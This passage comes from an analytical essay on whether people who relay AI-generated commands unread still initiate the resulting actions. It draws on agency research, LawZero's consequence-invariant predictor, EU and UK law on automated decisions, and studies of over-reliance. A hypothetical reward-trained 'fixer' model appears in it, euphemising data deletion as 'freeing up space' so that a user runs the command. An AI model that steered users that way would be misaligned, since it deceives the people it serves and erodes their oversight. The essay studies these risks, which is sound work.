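Huang and the students were not entirely passive channels, though. HuffPost UK's *Where's the Humanity in Artificial Intelligence?*, a commentary on the echoborg work, asks what would happen if the chatbot's messages became increasingly vitriolic, and when the speaker would refuse to go on. Presumably most people would refuse at some point. One rough test of how far someone has become a channel is how much the message could change before they stopped passing it on. Huang would probably have placed any legal move, however bad it looked. The shop owner would notice a change to a command far less readily than a change to plain English, so at the eighth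 command she is much closer to Huang than she is at message 15.

Supporters of the output-channel view can answer that habit has the same effect as a promise. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that the more people trust a tool, the less they check its answers before acting on them. Gwern's example is Google Maps, which Karnofsky had used to make the opposite point. So many drivers follow its directions that they change the traffic and "become appendages of the 'Tool' AI", though none of them agreed to obey it. The result can be worse for everyone, because a route that is quickest for each driver separately may be slow once they all take it.

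The case for this view is stronger when many people receive the same suggestion. If 10,000 people each have a 0.9 chance of following it, and they decide independently, about 9,000 will follow it, and the total will almost certainly fall between 8,900 and 9,100. The system could rely on that total nearly as much as on a motor, even though each person was free to refuse.

It proves less about a single user. Registrars can predict fairly well how many couples will marry next June, even though the couples decide for themselves.

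## The view that what counts is how the outputs were selected

Some people think an AI system is an agent if its training favoured answers for what they bring about. This is already true or false before anyone relays the answers, so in their view a system doesn't become an agent because somebody acts on its answers, however faithfully. The distinction is similar to the one between predicting next June's weddings, as a registrar might, and arranging them.

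The selection criterion is the standard by which training favours one output over another, such as accuracy or the result that the output achieves. In a 2025 discussion on LessWrong, mattmacdermott, apparently the researcher Matt MacDermott, argued that powerful agents are worrying because training selects their outputs to cause certain outcomes "even if you try to prevent those outcomes". Such a system has to give different outputs to people who would respond differently. This suggests testing whether the output would change to reach the same result if the person's way of responding changed.

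*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which MacDermott co-wrote, had already given a more formal version. It defined agents roughly as systems that would adapt their policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions affected the world differently. A person who finds the hot and cold taps swapped soon turns the other one, whereas a thermostat with its wires crossed keeps heating a room that is already too hot.

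### Two systems and one broken website

Suppose the shop owner could consult either of two systems. Developers trained the first, the predictor, only to estimate the chance that a given fix will bring a site back up if someone carries it out. They trained the second, the fixer, on thousands of practice repairs with many kinds of user, rewarding it whenever the site came back up.

| Her habit | What the predictor tells her | What the fixer tells her |
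|---|---|---|
| She runs whatever she sees | Emptying the log: 97 percent. Only restarting the shop software: 5 percent | To empty the log |
| She refuses any command that erases data | The same two numbers | To move the log elsewhere, or to "free up some space" with a command that erases it |
| She runs only the last command in each message | The same two numbers | The same commands, with the important one last |

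The predictor's answers can also depend on what she will do. If she asks whether the site will be back by noon, an accurate answer might be 90 percent if she runs everything and 15 percent if she refuses to erase files. But the predictor's answer changes because the likely result has changed, whereas the fixer changes its answer to keep the result the same.

Adapting to the user isn't sinister in itself, since a considerate technician would also offer to move the log for someone who hates erasing things. She should worry about the fixer calling the erasure "freeing up space". Its reward is the same for both replies, because the site comes back either way. Yudkowsky's planning oracle is like the predictor here, since neither gains anything from a euphemism.

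The test is about the system, but it also helps explain where her messages come from. If she relays the predictor's answers, the aim of getting the site back is hers, because the predictor was never trained towards any aim. Training may have partly shaped her next message if she relays the fixer's answers, because the fixer's training favoured whatever text gets users to send such messages.

### The exchange about Scientist AI

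The LessWrong discussion was about *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, including MacDermott. They proposed "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it, but could still help scientists choose experiments. One reader objected that the system was an agent if people planned to do the experiments it suggested or act on its advice in any way.

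Another participant replied that whether a model is an agent surely depends on its training, not on what people do with it afterwards. A third compared the situation to John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who understands no Chinese answers questions in it by following a rulebook. Some philosophers say that the whole room understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. In the same way, a model and a way of using it might together form an agent even if neither is one separately. For example, neither a program that ranks fixes nor a habit of running whatever is at the top of a list pursues a working website, but someone with both will keep going until the site works.

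The participant who had credited training then agreed to broaden "train" to "create", to include the software built around a model. The other side answered that creation happens in many places with a language model, and that even a prompt, if advanced enough, might affect how much of an agent the model is. If so, a summary pasted into a new session could count as a small part of creating the system that receives it.

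MacDermott accepted that people could get an agent from a predictor, either by connecting it to the world in a feedback loop or by asking it for plans. MacDermott rejected only the stronger claim that a system whose answers people use is as much of an agent as any other, and thought asking for plans was much less worrying than the loop. MacDermott's opponent found this plausible but not certain.

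The shop owner does both, since she follows a plan and pastes back the results. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Bengio's team, warns that bad actors could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by asking it what to do to achieve some goal and continuously feeding it the observations that follow from each action. The shop owner is not a bad actor, but her first eleven messages follow nearly the same procedure.

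### Playing the moves that a classifier likes

Bengio and colleagues had contrasted a chess-playing AI, which prefers winning to losing, with a classifier, which only sorts things into categories. Raymond D, another commenter, thought this distinction was too sharp, because an AI trained to classify chess moves by quality would become a player as soon as people called its outputs "moves".

Google DeepMind has built a chess model that works something like this. The blog post *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search* explains that the model sorts moves into 128 bins by the chance of winning that the chess program Stockfish would give each one. With a king and rook against a lone king, the model can't tell the winning moves apart, so it can keep playing them without ever giving checkmate, and the game may end as a draw by repetition. The developers avoided some of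 these draws by letting Stockfish finish games that were almost certainly won.

A player aiming for checkmate wouldn't behave like that, but for most of the game the opponent would struggle to notice the difference. The classifier's top-rated move is usually a strong reply to whatever defence the opponent chooses. If the test varies what the opponent does, the outputs change and still tend towards a win, so the classifier and the person playing its moves together look like an agent.

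The result is different if the test changes how the person moving the pieces behaves. Suppose this person starts playing the second-rated move every time. The classifier still rates the best move first, so the pair loses more games. A program trained with that person at the board and rewarded for wins would learn to put the best move second. Raymond D therefore seems right about the pair, and MacDermott about the classifier. This version of the test matters more for relaying, because the relayer corresponds to the person moving the pieces.

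Raymond D also pointed out that once a predictor's answers have any consistent causal path to the world, it is easy to build an agent by accident, even with no feedback. This applies directly to habitual relayers. Raymond D doubted that people could avoid creating agents as easily as they could choose to create them.

### Training a system to have no stake in the result

The view works only if someone can build a predictor whose answers don't depend on their effects. LawZero, a nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, is trying to build one. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how the predictor's training should work.

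They would train the predictor towards the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that a statement deserves once all the evidence is in:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here y is the statement in question, x is the context, and Dₙ is a fixed set of n observations. The prior, P₀, gives the probabilities before any of those observations. For example, suppose that full disks cause 10 percent of crashes like the shop owner's, and that a certain error message appears in 90 percent of full-disk crashes and 1 percent of the others. Once she sees the message, the probability of a full disk is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.009), or about 91 percent. The calculation doesn't depend on what she will do when she hears this number.

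The training score penalises any departure from the posterior. Developers also have to label the data, so that "the Flat Earth Society stated that the Earth is accelerating upward" is recorded as a fact about what someone said. The predictor then has to estimate whether the claim is true, and training gives it less incentive to imitate the people who make such claims.

The other main requirement, consequence invariance, is that developers may not reward, penalise or choose between versions of the predictor because of the actual or expected effects of people using its answers. They may not even release several versions and keep the one whose forecasts came true most often, because a version could make its forecasts come true by influencing events. The predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, and developers can add observed effects to the data for a later training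 run as ordinary records.

The formal definition uses a shuffle that leaves the past unchanged and rearranges possible futures while preserving their prior probabilities. If σ is such a shuffle, Q is a predictor and J is the training score, then J(Q) must equal J(σQ), and each training update must treat Q and σQ alike. A score that favoured one future over an equally likely one would break this rule.

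Bengio and colleagues then prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of some specified harm too far even with a safety filter in place:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any one level of training score, before training starts. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance would be at most one in 10,000.

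The proof is short, and nearly all the difficulty is in showing that C and R are small. Nobody can calculate either in practice. The paper argues that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In its example, a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies would have to misjudge 100 critical replies for each of 100 users. If each error had an independent 1 percent chance, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and one false belief, such as that a certain kind of reassurance is always harmless, could cause thousands of those errors together.

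The argument for a small C is that training contains no signal pointing towards harm, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. The safety case also depends on nobody having rigged the prior or the data, and on the honest posterior being safe enough behind the filter. LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), lists three things the argument doesn't cover: deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes, and larger agentic systems built on top of the predictor. A person who asks for the next step and pastes back each result is arguably building a small agentic system of this kind by hand.

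### Forecasts that make themselves true

In a footnote, MacDermott's comment set aside the case of self-fulfilling prophecies. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a World Cup player for Brazil who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. The forecast is accurate, so rewarding accuracy doesn't rule out this kind of influence.

Bengio and colleagues give a neater example, a number that goes up or down by one at each step. Any forecast between 25 and 75 percent becomes the actual chance of going up, so every forecast in that range is correct. A predictor could therefore keep the number near 10, without losing accuracy, by forecasting a 75 percent chance of "up" whenever the number was below 10 and 25 percent whenever it was above.

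A consequence-invariant predictor couldn't steer towards 10. Exchanging up and down is one of the permitted shuffles, so its forecasts of "up" at 5 and at −5 must add up to 100 percent. The predictor steering towards 10 gives 75 percent at both, for a total of 150. But a predictor steering towards zero would give 25 percent at 5 and 75 percent at −5, which the rule allows because they add up to 100. The paper acknowledges this gap, and also that outsiders would find it hard to check a system for invariance from its behaviour alone.

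The shop owner could face the same problem. Suppose that if she hears she has an 85 percent chance of fixing the site, she keeps trying and succeeds 85 percent of the time, but if she hears 20 percent, she gets discouraged and succeeds 20 percent of the time. Either forecast would be accurate, so the choice between them has to depend on something other than accuracy.

One proposal in the 2025 paper is to forecast what would happen in an imagined world that the AI doesn't affect. That might give her a figure of 60 percent, which would be right for people who never hear a forecast but wrong for her. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) suggest that during training the predictor should be asked only how likely an event would be if the system announced a given number, and that this should be repeated for many numbers. Each question fixes the announcement, so the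 predictor can't gain by choosing a convenient one. They say getting accurate answers to such questions is still an open problem.

When each of several forecasts would come true if it were made, Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to separate software with rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the forecast with the lowest risk of harm. This seems sensible, but the forecast is then chosen partly for its consequences. This can be defended because people wrote the rule and can read it.

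### Accurate answers put straight to use

One participant in the LessWrong exchange accepted that a predictor would probably be safe if its answers reached the world through some random process. But people want to use the answers directly, for example by asking what code to put into a robot and then installing that code. This leaves open whether a system trained only for truth could still push events in some direction when people use it this way.

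It probably could. Suppose the shop owner always asks which single command is most likely to bring the site back, and runs whichever ranks first. Deleting five years of order records might free more space than emptying the log, and so have a 99 percent chance of working against the log's 97. The predictor would be right to rank it first, but she would lose her records. Nothing in the predictor's training favoured that loss. It would happen because she chose commands only by their chance of restoring the site.

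Supporters of the view can accept all this and still argue that the two systems would differ if she asked what else the command would destroy. The predictor's training gives it no reason to play down the loss. The fixer was rewarded when sites came back online, so it may have learned to give whatever answer gets her to proceed. LawZero's safety filter runs a similar check automatically. Before releasing an answer, it estimates how much the release would raise the risk of a harm its designers have specified, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

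The difference helps only if she or the filter's designers know what to ask about. Bensinger's worry about extremely ambitious plans also remains, because the selection test is about where a plan came from, not what it would do.

### Where today's chat models fall

Today's chat models are trained partly by prediction and partly by reward. They first learn to predict the next word of text written by people, who often write to persuade. Developers then reward replies that human judges prefer, which Bengio and colleagues describe as rewarding outputs for their effects on the judges. Developers also reward success at tasks, such as writing code that passes its tests.

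MacDermott put training methods on a spectrum by how likely they are to produce a dangerous agent. Methods rank higher the more they depend on outcomes, the longer the period over which they measure those outcomes, the more closely they have the system interact with the world, and the more of the world lies between the system and the result. A system trained for years on a company's share price, taking many actions a second, would be at the top. Training current language models on task results is "many steps down from that", and a pure predictor is at the bottom. Raymond D agreed that there was a spectrum but expected most of the proposed safeguards to fail for systems with superhuman abilities.

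The shop owner's chatbot therefore falls somewhere in the middle, and its commands may fall at a different point from its explanations. When software runs the commands in practice tasks, training favours commands that work, and no hesitant person has to be persuaded to run them. Ratings from human judges influence the wording instead. A model could learn effective commands from the first kind of training and agreeable descriptions from the second, without ever being rewarded for getting a nervous shopkeeper to press enter. Training would have selected her summary for its effect on the next session only if it rewarded results that far ahead, and she can't tell from the chat whether it did.

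She also wouldn't learn much by telling the chatbot that she refuses to erase anything, because it would probably offer to move the log instead, as a good technician would. A more useful experiment would have many users report the same fault, some relaxed about erasing files and some reluctant, and compare how the model describes the risk of one particular command to each group. If the reluctant users got milder warnings, that would be evidence that the model was choosing its words to get the command run.

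## The view that initiation is shared and comes in degrees

People who hold a fourth view think that starting a call has several parts, and that the shop owner and the chatbot each supplied some of them. They therefore reject the assumption that one party must have started it. On their account, the shop owner's share shrank during the repair, from most of the initiating at message 1 to little of it at message 15, and nobody needs to find the exact message at which she stopped.

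### Goals, awareness, planning and hands

The list of ingredients comes mainly from owencb's LessWrong post *Decomposing Agency* (2024), which names four features that people expect an agent to have: goals, situational awareness (knowing how things stand), planning capacity, and implementation capacity (the ability to act in the world). For example, someone making tea wants a cup, knows where the kettle is, thinks of going downstairs to put it on, and has working hands and legs. One person normally has all four features, but owencb proposes that they can also sit in different parts of a system, as long as something passes information between the parts.

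In many ordinary arrangements, people share initiation to different degrees. A person who sees a coach or a therapist describes her situation and gets suggestions, so she hands over only the planning. The post puts ChatGPT in this group because ChatGPT has no independent view of the user's circumstances. An employee who builds a website to a brief works out the details and does the work, but the employer decided the site was worth building. A doctor treating a patient in a coma supplies everything except the goal, which is to do what the patient would want.

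The arrangement closest to relaying pairs a "passive actor", which has the goal and the ability to act, with a planning oracle, which supplies the planning and the knowledge of the situation. A patient is a passive actor when a doctor runs tests, makes a diagnosis and prescribes treatment for the patient to follow at home. A public company can be one too. It has a goal (making money for its shareholders) and can sign contracts, but its board does the thinking. When the board picks a chief executive, the company still makes the appointment.

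The shop owner gradually became a passive actor by continuing to paste output, without deciding to. At message 1 the model had only what she had typed, so it was in the coach's position. Each block of output she pasted gave it more information about the server, and by message 8 it could assess the disk better than she could. She had supplied all of this information herself but could interpret little of it.

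A passive actor still has a goal of her own. At message 15 the shop owner mostly didn't have one, and the post doesn't describe such a case. Its closest example is a pure tool such as a spade, which provides only implementation capacity.

owencb thinks that planning can in principle come without ulterior motives, since people can work out how they would break into a house without wanting to. Building a strong planner that has none may be harder, and users may also worry that developers have put one in. One of the post's own examples shows how it could happen. It imagines a medical AI trained on which recommendations to patients led to good outcomes. Those outcomes depend partly on whether patients follow the advice, so such a system would have the same problem as the fixer.

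### The trigger and the power to stop

Two more features matter for relaying: the trigger, which is the act that makes a call happen, and the power to stop. They hardly need separate entries when one person has the other four, because that person decides when to begin and when to give up. But if the features are split among different parties, someone has to hold these two as well.

Software engineers already separate some controls from the model. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a typical AI agent in which the software around the model (the runtime) holds the permissions, the rules for retrying after an error and the criteria for stopping.

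Developers can also limit which tools a runtime may use or how fast it acts. When the shop owner does the runtime's job by hand, only she can apply such limits, and she doesn't apply them if she relays text without reading it. A careless person may therefore restrain a model less than well-written software would.

The same paper treats the location of control as a continuous range. Near one end, people and institutions keep the authority to act, and the model only advises. The same chat window can belong at different points in the range, depending on who is using it and how. It looks advisory, but according to the paper, "control can leak through recommendation channels", and people who are officially in charge can stop being effective controllers.

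### Three versions of the repair

The shop owner could have handled the repair in three ways. She could have understood each command and changed some of them. She could have relayed everything unread but still wanted only to get her site back. Or she could have relayed everything unread while the model also chose the goal, as with the plan to move her database.

| Part | Understands and edits each step | Relays unread, her goal | Relays unread, the model's goal |
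|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Hers | Hers | The model's |
| Situational awareness | Shared | The model's, from facts she passes on | The model's, from facts she passes on |
| Planning | Shared: the model drafts and she revises | The model's | The model's |
| Carrying out | Hers | Hers | Hers |
| Trigger | Hers | Hers | Hers |
| Power to stop | Hers, and she can see a bad step coming | Hers, but only the result can warn her | Hers, but she has no clear result to check |

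The bottom row changes even though she could close the laptop in every version, because losing one part can make another less useful. If she wants her site back, she can at least notice that it is still down after ten commands and get help. If the model chose the goal, she may not know what success looks like, so the model also ends up deciding when the job is finished.

Her share of the initiating falls from left to right however one weighs the parts, because in each column she loses some part of it and gains none. Other comparisons depend on the weighting. Jack Clark supplied the goal for his search tool but left most of the triggering and the work to software. The shop owner in the last column triggered every call and ran every command towards a goal she hadn't thought of. Clark initiated more if goals count most, and she did if triggers count most. "Degrees" may therefore be slightly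 misleading, since it suggests a single scale.

### The credit score that was already a decision

European law has had to grade human involvement for practical reasons. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Automatic refusal of an online loan application is a standard example. The right does not apply if a contract requires such a decision, legislation authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from judging someone's behaviour solely by automated processing.

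A company could get around the word "solely" by paying someone to click "confirm". Regulators have tried to prevent this. In a 2019 summary of British and European guidance, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data-protection regulator, said that reviewers should not "routinely" apply a system's recommendation and that they need the "authority and competence" to go against it.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA. SCHUFA is a German company that scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts. A lender turned down a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and wanted it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights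 secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

The Court didn't accept that last argument, which resembles the view that the shop owner starts every call. The German court that referred the case had found that when someone applies to a bank for a loan, too low a score leads to refusal "in almost all cases". The CJEU held that if a third party "draws strongly" on the score, producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22. It also reasoned that if the score were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA wouldn't have to give the applicant an explanation under the rules on automated decisions, and the bank generally wouldn't have the information to give one.

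Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling depends on a factual finding about how closely banks follow the score. SCHUFA could send the same score to two lenders, and producing it might count as a decision if the lender almost always follows it, but only as information if the lender weighs it against many other factors. This is nearly the reverse of the view about selection, on which a system's status is settled before anyone uses its answers. The more reliably the shop owner ran the model's suggestions, the closer they would come to being decisions.

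However, the judges left open the possibility that the bank's refusal is also a decision, so the ruling doesn't reduce the bank to a mere channel. Two parties can each make a decision in the same chain of events, which fits the idea of shared initiation.

### A click that doesn't count

Britain has rewritten its version of the rule. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Companies may now make most significant decisions this way, as long as people can find out about them, contest them and get a human to intervene. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

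According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a report on recruitment, the regulator applies the test by considering whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Someone who applies the system's output without properly considering it is not meaningfully involved.

Most of the employers in that study thought their software supported their decisions, because a manager always made the final selection, but the regulator disagreed. In one example, a tool marks job candidates red, amber or green. The manager can see every candidate's answers and is trained to review all the scores, but in practice concentrates on the greens and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The regulator treats those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicks to make each one.

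The test applies to each decision separately, so the same manager can be meaningfully involved in the decision about a green candidate but not in the one about a red candidate ten seconds later. The shop owner could likewise be involved at message 15, where she can read the plan, and barely involved at the eighth command. The regulator also says that helping to design or configure the tool isn't enough, because that happens before there is any particular decision to influence. By the same reasoning, asking for the site back at message 1 wouldn't by itself make her meaningfully involved in emptying the log.

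A separate ICO guidance page, *What are the ADM safeguards?*, distinguishes human involvement, which happens while someone is making the decision, from human intervention, which is a review afterwards. A review might get a rejected candidate an interview, but it couldn't restore the contents of the log file.

British guidance is still changing. In *What is ADM?* (2026), a draft dated 31 March, the ICO tells organisations to consider together whether a system is making a decision about a person, whether the decision is significant and whether it is solely automated. In November, the ICO still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming in *AdTech 3.0* (2026). It was also collecting evidence about AI agents until 20 November, on topics including record-keeping and who counts as the controller (the party legally responsible for the data), according to Rijo's *UK ICO gives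 AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026).

The Dutch regulator fined Uber nearly €825 million, one of the largest recent penalties, for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings, as the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports. France's regulator, the CNIL, worked with the Dutch on the case, and its *Automated decisions* describes a "complete absence of human intervention". That absence makes the case easy to classify, so it gives little guidance about someone who clicks without reading. Uber has appealed.

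### Whom these rules protect

All of these rules protect the person a decision is about. In the SCHUFA case that was the loan applicant, and the bank's employees mattered only for what they did or didn't do for her. Nobody was making a decision about the shop owner. She pressed the keys, and she and her customers bore the consequences.

The rules also don't depend on who started the computation. A loan applicant starts the process by applying, and nobody thinks this makes the refusal her own decision. The Court looked beyond the bank because the applicant would otherwise have had nobody to ask for an explanation. That reason has no obvious equivalent for a woman repairing her own server.

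The cases show that courts and regulators can look beyond the fact that a person clicked and ask how much that person contributed to the decision, but they don't establish that she had stopped initiating her calls. Whatever the answers imply, it is useful to ask of people who relay prompts whether they had authority and competence, and whether they really considered what they were passing on.

### Tracking and tracing

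In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a more general standard, with autonomous weapons particularly in mind. Drawing on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, they set two conditions for "meaningful human control" beyond having a human somewhere in the process. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition requires its outcomes to trace back to at least one person who understands what the system can do and appreciates that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

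One way to test tracking is to change the shop owner's reasons and see whether the commands change. Suppose she would want to keep the last thousand lines of the log. If she reads and edits the commands, she changes the relevant one and saves those lines. If she relays them unread, the plan can reflect only the reasons she has already given, and this one might not occur to her unless she sees the word "erase".

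A plan can track her reasons even if the goal wasn't her idea. The model proposed the database job, but its plan was still responding to her reasons if it would have dropped the job on learning that she planned to close the shop next month. The plan wasn't responding to them if the model would have listed the job regardless. This test is nearly the opposite of the one for the fixer, because here it is a good sign if the plan changes when her reasons do.

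Tracing is harder to satisfy when she relays the command without reading it. She knows what the shop is worth to her but not what the command does. Somebody at the company that made the chatbot understands its abilities and usual mistakes but has never heard of her server. The standard requires at least one person with the right understanding, and two people who each have half of it don't clearly qualify.

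The tracing condition also doesn't depend on who performs the final action. Aja Huang, who placed AlphaGo's stones, satisfies it quite well for the program's moves because he helped write the program and understood what it could do. He would have satisfied it just as well if someone else had placed the stones. Tracing is therefore a good test of whether people in general control a system, but a poor test of whether the person pressing send is an independent initiator. To test that, one has to ask whether the outcome traces back to her in particular.

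### Drawing a line anyway

A rule that an AI may act only when a person initiates the action can be applied only if there is a yes-or-no answer to whether a person did, and "she supplied three of the six parts" doesn't give one. If each message differs only slightly from the one before, any line between them will also look arbitrary, and people with something to gain will argue about which side they are on.

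The usual reply is that laws often draw lines through continuous quantities, and put them in different places for different purposes. British law sets a lower alcohol limit for pilots than for drivers. Section 80 similarly sets different thresholds for human involvement. For the intelligence services, a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives nobody "an opportunity" to "accept, reject or influence" it. All three versions of the repair would have enough human involvement to pass that test, since the shop owner could have refused any step. Only the version in which she edits clearly passes the stricter test for ordinary companies.

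Who initiated a relayed prompt also depends on why the question is being asked. To count how many calls happen with no person present, it is enough to know who or what sent each one. To decide whether a new session should treat a pasted summary as the user's own wishes, one needs to know whose goal it expresses. Blame for a lost file depends more on what the user understood. The standard can even change within one session. `systemctl status nginx` changes nothing on the server, so it matters little whether the user read it, while a command that permanently erases a file deserves a stricter standard.

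This answers the complaint that no line can be drawn, but people still have to be able to apply the line. No machine can measure how carefully someone read a command in the way one can measure alcohol in the blood. The ICO found a similar problem among employers, who could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too much on the scores. It tells them either to ensure meaningful human involvement for every candidate or to treat the decisions as automated and apply the safeguards.

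A similar default for relaying would treat an unedited message as the model's unless there was evidence that the person had considered it. This would be unfair to people who read the message carefully and agreed with it. The default might still be justified before a command that erases data, where it would only add an extra question. It would not be justified when deciding whether to hold someone responsible, because anyone could then escape blame by not reading the message.

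## How much people check before they relay

Treating unedited messages as the model's would be more unfair if many people read them carefully before sending them. If people usually read what they pass on and change what they dislike, their power to refuse has a real effect, which supports the view that they start every call. If they rarely do, they look more like an output channel. Anthropic's feedback-loop figures can't settle this, because transcripts don't show what people read.

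### Steps that people skip

Researchers often measure reliance by counting how often people accept a model's answers. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, instead compared what people did with an estimate of what they would have done without AI. Software recorded each person's clicks, keystrokes and screen, and a language model turned the recording into a list of steps, such as editing a file or testing a page. Another model then replaced each step that used AI with the steps an average person would need to get the same result alone. The score is the share of steps that AI saved:

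(m − n) / m

Here n is the number of steps the person took, and m is the number in the imagined version without AI. Suppose the shop owner's repair took 20 steps and an average person without AI would have needed 50, including a lot of searching. Her score would be (50 − 20)/50, or 0.6. If she had also spent ten steps looking up commands in a manual, those steps would count toward both n and m, and her score would be (60 − 30)/60, or 0.5. So checking lowers the score, but someone who checks a lot can still have a high one.

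The model also sorted the AI-assisted steps by what people did with the output. "Reuse" means using the output with little or no change, and the model's instructions give the example of running a command that the AI provided. "Apply" means visibly adapting an idea from the output. "Pushback" means questioning or correcting output that seems wrong, and "reject" means that the later steps show no clear sign of the output. All twelve of the shop owner's commands would count as reuse. If she had changed the eighth to copy the log to another disk first, that would probably count as applying.

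These labels describe what people did with the output, but mostly don't capture how much they thought about it first. An administrator who studies a command for five minutes and runs it unchanged gets the same label as someone who pastes it within four seconds.

To test the score, 40 freelance programmers built small web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. Earlier research had found that people rely on tools more under time pressure, so a good measure should give the one-hour group higher scores. The one-hour group did score higher, averaging 0.45 against 0.31. It reused 25.6 percent of outputs and rejected 15.6 percent, while the four-hour group reused 11.9 percent and rejected 22.8 percent. The programmers applied or pushed back on the rest, about 59 percent in the one-hour group and 65 percent in the four-hour group, so even those with less time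 usually did more with the output than pass it along.

This is decent evidence for the first view, at least for people who know the work. The programmers had all completed at least three coding projects on the platform that recruited them and regularly used AI tools. The evidence may not apply to novices, who can't easily adapt a command they don't understand.

Afterwards the programmers answered ten questions about how their own programs worked. Higher scores went with worse answers, but the correlation was weak (−0.145). It strengthened to −0.44 once Padmakumar and colleagues left out 11 people who had fairly high scores and still understood their programs well. Leaving people out after seeing their results makes the second figure much less convincing. Some people can hand over many steps and still keep track of them, as these 11 did. Five said they had used AI for features they didn't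 know how to build, and one of the group described planning back and forth with the model.

### Following wrong answers

Experiments with planted mistakes give more direct evidence, because the researchers know when the AI is wrong. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. In three experiments, 1,372 people answered questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose puzzles have tempting wrong answers. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

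According to Gizmodo, people who could consult a chatbot did so about half the time and accepted its correct answers 93 percent of the time. Kyle Orland's Ars Technica article, *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking*, reports that in the pooled results, people accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2 percent of the time and overruled it 19.7 percent of the time. Shaw and Nave found that people accepted faulty reasoning more often if they trusted AI more, had lower fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems), or were less inclined toward effortful thinking.

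"Minimal scrutiny" is partly an inference. Many people get these puzzles wrong without a chatbot, so some of those who agreed with a wrong answer might have reached it by themselves.

The third experiment, with 450 people, tested a way to reduce the problem. Half of them earned a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was right. PsyPost reports that this group rejected 42 percent of the faulty advice, while the others rejected 20 percent. Since the money and the feedback came together, the experiment can't show which one helped.

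*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested feedback without a bonus. Students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up. On the first four questions, it always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. The fifth question measured how far the students still followed it.

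The third of the four experiments had 420 students. The fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. The chatbot always argued for the wrong answer. Some students saw the correct answer after each question and some didn't. Others had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint naming an answer. The table gives the share who switched to the wrong answer on the fifth question.

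| Source of advice and its record on the first four questions | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, always right | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation, always wrong | 21% | 48% |
| One-line hint, always right | 25% | 19% |
| One-line hint, always wrong | 6% | 16% |

Students who got feedback learned to distrust a chatbot that kept being wrong. Without feedback, the chatbot's record made no significant difference, and nearly half the students gave up a correct answer they had been almost sure of, even though they had read beforehand that the chatbot might not always be correct.

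The shop owner knows less about servers than these students knew about the questions they knew best. In the first two experiments, students felt unsure about the fifth question. On that question, a chatbot that had been wrong four times persuaded 61 percent of students who got feedback and 89 percent of those who didn't, although it was right about half the time. Students without feedback rated the always-wrong chatbot as incorrect more often than the always-right one, but they followed it just as much.

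An ordinary chatbot isn't instructed to mislead anyone, so these rates are more of a stress test than an estimate of everyday behaviour. The effect of feedback probably applies more widely. Jones and colleagues also found that trust started high and fell when people saw mistakes, which is a reason to worry about long exchanges where people don't see any mistakes.

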